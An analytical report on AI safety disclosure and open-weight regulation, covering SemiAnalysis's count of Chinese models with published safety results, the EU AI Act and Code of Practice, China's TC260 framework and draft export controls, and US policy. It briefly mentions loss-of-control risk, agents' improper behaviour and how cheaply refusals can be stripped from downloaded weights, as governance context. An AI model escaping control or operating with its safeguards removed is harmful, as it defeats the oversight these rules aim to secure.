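SemiAnalysis found that nine leading Chinese developers had published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models (3.6%) they released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models, about 1% of the total, had results available by the day of launch.

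According to Arab48, SemiAnalysis reviewed model cards, release notes and technical reports. It counted only documents that gave a figure or a substantive finding about a named model, for instance on harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities. It didn't count general statements that the developer had tested the model. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, which leaves 13 that presumably had only such general statements.

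The definition is sensible, but the percentage makes the companies look worse than a count of major releases probably would. The 857 models include 116 research models and many versions of the same product. SemiAnalysis didn't carry results over from one version to another, so a company that released a model in ten sizes and published tests of only the largest would score 10%. The period also starts in 2021, before such reports were common anywhere. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies, because companies name versions differently.

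The definition may also be too generous, because it counts results on dangerous abilities. A company that advertises its model's hacking scores could qualify without having tested any safeguard. GLM-5.3's model card might qualify on that basis.

The figure measures what companies publish, and they may test models without publishing the results. CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 and works with the AI Industry Alliance to get companies to take part, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

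SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattack, biological risks and loss of control, a finding that holds however versions are counted. The count stopped before DeepSeek promised a model card with every general-purpose release and before Tencent promised its report on Hy4, so the rate may rise. Some releases come with very little information of any kind. When DeepSeek updated V4-Pro in August, Willison could find no obvious announcement page. As far as he could tell, the benchmark results were first posted in DeepSeek's WeChat group, then on Reddit, where moderators deleted the post, and finally as a table on the forum Hacker News.

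SemiAnalysis didn't provide a comparable count of American open-weight models, and none appears to exist. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some major launches, but most of those models are closed. The closest comparison is from the Future of Life Institute, which assesses companies' general practices rather than counting models. It calls Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and tells Meta to set up audits of its safety framework.

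A fair comparison would apply SemiAnalysis's rule to every size and variant of Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi, Meta's Llama and Nvidia's models. American developers might do better on their flagships, but their overall percentage could still be low because they also often describe a whole family of models in one document.

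## How developers respond to laws and government pressure

None of the European Union, China or the United States bans publishing model weights outright. The EU places legal duties on developers, China has proposed export licences for the weights of its most advanced models, and the US federal government has relied mostly on encouragement and voluntary tests. Companies' decisions about what to sign, lobby against or withdraw from a market are fairly good evidence of which rules they can accept, because these decisions usually require them to give something up.

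### The European exemption and where it ends

The rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act took effect in August 2025. Developers must write technical documentation for regulators and inform companies that build on their models, and those based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. An open-source developer can skip all three if it publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free licence. It must still have a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. This division is sensible because nobody can work out from the weights what the developer trained the model on.

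To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions, a model must have a free and open-source licence. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that limit the number of users, restrict a model to research, or require a separate agreement for some commercial uses. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Mistral Large 4 all have special conditions for companies that host them, so they probably don't qualify.

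The exemption also ends when a model poses *systemic risk*, meaning that it is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to open models too because, according to the Act's preamble, it may be harder to make a model comply once its weights are public.

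The largest open-weight models probably exceed the compute threshold. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates that the Chinese models with the most training compute used about 2 × 10^25 operations.

Small models can stay below the threshold and still be quite capable. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. Training a model with 27 billion weights on that many tokens would take 6 × (27 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12), or about 5.8 × 10^24, operations. Qwen 3.8 27B, which scored almost as well as GLM-5.2 on a general index, may fall below the threshold, depending on how much text Alibaba used to train it.

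### Who signed the European code

In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter requires signatories to assess four dangers (CBRN weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to decide in advance how much risk they would accept.

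Mistral signed, as did OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Cohere. A week before Mistral announced its decision, Arthur Mensch had joined the heads of more than 40 European companies in asking the EU to pause the Act's main duties for two years. Signing was still reasonable, because the law was going to apply anyway and the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Mistral also sells to banks and governments, which presumably prefer a supplier that regulators trust.

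Mistral's signature means that, if Large 4 poses systemic risk, the company has to give the Commission's AI Office a written framework with its criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission may therefore know what test result would have stopped the model's release, even though the public doesn't.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also predicted that it would hold back European companies that wanted to build on advanced models. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but it must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

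A year earlier, in July 2024, Meta had gone further and said it would not release its next multimodal Llama models (which process images as well as text) in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. The Llama 3.2 licence then denied people and companies based there the rights to those models. The dispute was mostly about privacy law and the use of Europeans' posts as training data, so it shows little about Meta's view of catastrophic risk.

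No Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025, and none appears to have joined since. Tencent avoided the question for a time by releasing its Hunyuan models under licences that did not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. It later released Hy3 under Apache 2.0, which excludes no country. DeepSeek hasn't signed, but its policy of December 2026 covers nearly the same four dangers as the European code. DeepSeek may have borrowed the list or drawn on the same international discussion.

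The code also exempts a signatory from the measures against theft if its model is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

### Beijing's encouragement and its warnings

Xi Jinping put openness first among his proposals when he opened the World AI Conference in July 2026. Two months later, a Chinese standards committee expressed much more concern in a document it issued.

The committee, known as TC260, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every year since 2024. Version 2.0, of September 2025, warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and that people could lose control of it. TC260 prepared version 3.0 with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of China's internet regulator, and released it on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In its preface, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework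 3.0* (2026) describes a jump in automated cyberattacks and says that models have begun to improve themselves and that their development might outpace people's ability to predict and control it. A page later, it calls promoting innovation the first priority.

The framework isn't binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company. According to the interviewer, version 3.0 sets red lines for how people download and use open-source models. These red lines concern users' conduct rather than a developer's decision to publish a model.

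Binding rules are developing faster for agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that a policy issued in May requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Moonshot can interrupt an agent on its own servers, but not one that somebody else has built from downloaded weights. If the standard requires model developers to be able to interrupt such agents, it could restrict open release even if it doesn't mention weights.

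### What the draft export controls would restrict

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the proposals include a ban on exporting AI technology that generates and disguises malicious code, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also include a licence requirement for exporting tools that find software flaws above a certain standard, and for exporting the core technology of the most advanced models, including their weights.

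A model counts as advanced if it meets any one of three tests:

- **Its training took at least 10^26 operations.** ChinaTalk says no released Chinese model had reached this by 20 October.
- **It has at least 2 trillion weights.** Four Chinese models did: Kimi K3, Baidu's Ernie 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8.
- **It ranks among the world's top ten.** The ranking can concern general performance, a special skill, usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft doesn't name a ranking body.

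The last test is by far the broadest, because a model of modest size could need a licence if it is one of the ten best at finding software flaws. DeepSeek and Z.ai had released no models above 2 trillion weights, but their models could still meet this test.

#### Whether the draft reaches published weights

The controls don't cover technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so anyone could keep using the copies of Kimi K3 that are already public.

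A new model is different because its weights are still private when the developer decides to release them. The ministries propose "automatic" licences for new models. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a state-media report, says these would let an export go ahead once the company registers it. The draft therefore permits open release but requires a licence for it. If officials later became worried about a particular model, they could refuse the licence or stop issuing it automatically.

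Automatic licences would apply only to restricted technology, not banned technology. A general model that can write excellent malware might be hard to classify, and a cautious developer could reduce that ability before release to avoid a dispute over which category applies.

The rules for hosted services are looser. Selling access to a restricted model through an API or an app wouldn't count as an export, but installing it on a foreign customer's servers would. If the Chinese company owns the foreign servers, it could get an automatic licence, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A company that doesn't want to apply for a licence therefore has a small extra reason to keep its weights private and sell access, which also brings in more money.

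The controls are only partly about safety. The Commerce Ministry cites misuse against critical systems as a reason for them, but ChinaTalk interprets the rules on advanced models as mainly protecting intellectual property. Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards its models' cyber capabilities as strategic assets. A government with that motive might want its companies to develop a strong hacking model but keep it in the country.

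### What DeepSeek and MiniMax were cleared to do

The comment period ended on 15 November, and the ministries don't appear to have issued a final list. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still calls the list a proposal. But one requirement took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any listed technology. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) gives the licensing of model weights as an example of what they must register. The law firm adds that registration is not the same as an export licence.

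Within a week of the announcement, a social-media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing and overseas use. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) describes this as approval, which may be too strong a word. MiniMax said only that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of "some recently released and upcoming models", according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the state-media report identified no model versions, destination countries or authorisation documents.

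The clearances suggest that officials wanted to reassure the industry, but they are weak evidence about how the government would treat a model with dangerous abilities, because nobody has said what those two companies' models could do or whether anyone examined them.

Chinese companies had lobbied through consultation before the public saw the draft. UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* cites a state-media account that officials began work on the draft in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies. Two lawyers quoted in the article had compared the published text with a version from a few months earlier and said it reflected several of the companies' concerns. An American company would probably have filed a public comment, so outsiders could have read what it asked for. No one outside the consultation knows whether the companies proposed the automatic licence for open-sourcing.

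### How far the new caution follows from the draft

| Date in 2026 | What the government did | What developers did |
|---|---|---|
| First half | Began drafting the export controls | Alibaba kept Qwen3.7-Max closed |
| July | Xi encouraged open source | Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights; Alibaba promised those of Qwen3.8-Max |
| August | | Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for testing; Tencent published Hy4 Preview |
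| 14 September | TC260 released Framework 3.0 | |
| 16 October | Published the draft controls and required registration | |
| 23 October | | Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro with reduced hacking ability |
| 4 November | | Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights; Tencent withheld Hy4's |
| 11 to 23 November | Comment period ended | Alibaba and Z.ai launched flagships without weights |
| 3 December | | DeepSeek published its release policy |

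Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro only a week after the draft came out. Filtering the training data must have taken much longer than that, so the published draft can't have prompted the filtering. Tencent probably also decided to filter Hy4's training data before 16 October.

But the government had consulted leading companies for months before publication, so Z.ai, Moonshot and Tencent may have known by August that officials were worried about hacking tools. None of them appears to have said whether it took part in the consultations. Z.ai's August delay is therefore weaker evidence of independent concern than the public dates suggest, though the summer's break-ins and the model's test scores would have been reason enough to delay.

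Companies that withheld weights in November could easily have decided to do so after the draft, since they can make that choice in an afternoon. Ding and Anderson report that early that month an official at China's main economic planning agency also said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. There is also an older, commercial explanation for why Alibaba kept its flagship model closed.

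Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro is a counterexample. The model scored near the top of a general index in October, so it would almost certainly have met the top-ten test, yet Moonshot published the weights 19 days after the draft. The new rules evidently didn't make such releases impossible. The remaining companies either had other reasons to wait or expected the government to treat them less favorably.

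ChinaTalk sees an incentive for developers with models over the limit to publish them before the rules become final rather than wait, because the rules won't cover anything already in the public domain. Announcing a control in advance could therefore lead to a few rushed releases, which is a bad outcome if the purpose is safety.

DeepSeek's policy came seven weeks after the draft, and DeepSeek could have started work on it before or after the draft appeared. The policy goes further than the draft in one respect, because it requires DeepSeek's own ethics committee to approve the release of its stronger models. The draft's export thresholds depend on size, training and rankings, and the ministries propose automatic licences for open release.

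### American policy since 2024

The first large American inquiry into open weights ended in favour of them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, to study open weights, and the agency asked for public comments in early 2024. Meta and Hugging Face argued against restrictions. OpenAI defended both open releases and hosted services, but said developers should test modified versions of a model that others might create before publishing its weights. OpenAI did this testing for gpt-oss a year later.

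In its July 2024 report, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and build the ability to act.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule that controlled the weights of certain closed models, as FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports. The rule exempted published weights. Nvidia objected that it would do nothing for American security, although the company's complaint was mostly about the controls on chips. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May.

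Companies then told the new administration what they wanted in its AI Action Plan. In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI called DeepSeek state-controlled and suggested that the United States and its allies ban Chinese-made models that create security risks. Anthropic asked for government testing of powerful models and tighter chip controls. The plan, published that July, encouraged open weights and left release decisions to developers. It also directed the government to evaluate Chinese models, which CAISI has since done.

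By July 2026, OpenAI publicly supported open weights, and no large developer was openly campaigning for a ban on Chinese models. Start-ups and Mark Zuckerberg opposed a ban, and Dario Amodei saw little use in one. The public record may be incomplete, as OpenAI's earlier filing shows, because a company can ask for a restriction in a technical submission that few people read and support openness in a widely read letter.

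In August, the administration decided to leave open-weight models out of its voluntary safety tests. This saves small American developers some work, but it means the tests don't cover the models for which testing before release matters most.

#### The bills in Congress

In September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws. Blocking an open-weight model could work only if officials acted before its publication, so the bill would in effect require a review of each powerful release. Such a requirement is close to what Amodei has asked for and hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's objection to a rigid review process.

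The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, would promote American open models and require the government to issue regular public notices about the risks of models from "foreign adversaries" such as China. Global Times' *GT Voice* attacks the notices as a double standard. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) reports that the bill had begun to move through Congress by early September. Neither outlet names a developer that supports or opposes it. The bill would give American developers of open-weight models much of what the signatories of the July letter wanted, which was support without new restrictions, and would also help them compete with Chinese developers.

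Public warnings are much milder than a ban. They could be useful if they are based on published tests and apply the same standard to American models. A company choosing between Qwen and an American model would learn very little about which is safer from a notice that mentions only Chinese models.

### Which remedies developers accept

These rules differ most in how they decide which models to cover and what happens to open ones:

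| Rule | Status | Models covered | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | In force | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Same duties as closed models |
| US export rule of January 2025 | Rescinded | Closed models above 10^26 operations | Exempt |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Same duties, including for some altered copies |
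| China's draft export controls | Proposed | 10^26 operations, 2 trillion weights or a global top-ten place | Exempt if already public; automatic licence if new |

Developers disagree less about whether to test models than about whether anyone else can act on the results. Anthropic accepts mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models. Mistral and the other signatories of the European code have accepted a version of this, though they mostly run the tests themselves. Meta is willing to test under its own framework but refused to sign the code. DeepSeek has promised assessments, but no outsider can enforce them.

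In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposes that Congress give the leading American laboratories the protection from antitrust law they want when they cooperate against security threats, including distillation. In return, the laboratories would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent evaluation. This would give them a reason to submit to outside tests. But a company facing a release deadline will want its model to pass, so the evaluators would need enough independence to make the company miss the deadline if necessary.

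Almost nobody objects to **exemptions for small models**, because they protect universities and start-ups, but it is hard to choose a measure of size. ChinaTalk notes that developers can design a model to stay just under a limit of 2 trillion weights. Training computation is harder to disguise, but better methods keep producing more capable models with the same amount. A threshold based on tests of dangerous skills would avoid both problems. Someone would have to test each model to find out whether it was exempt, though a simple first test could settle most cases.

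Developers of open-weight models generally want the law to punish people who misuse a model, not the company that published it. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. A developer would also have stayed responsible for copies that other people altered, unless those people spent at least $10 million on fine-tuning. Meta argued that this would discourage open release. OpenAI and Google also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and later said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

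Meta's argument was reasonable, since a developer can't supervise what strangers do with a model they download. But removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million and is entirely predictable, so it is reasonable to expect a developer to plan for it. Punishing only the user also works badly when investigators can't find them or when they are a hacker employed by a foreign government.

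A developer could be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions before release, such as testing a version of the model without refusals, rather than for every crime someone later commits with it. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss would probably have met this standard.
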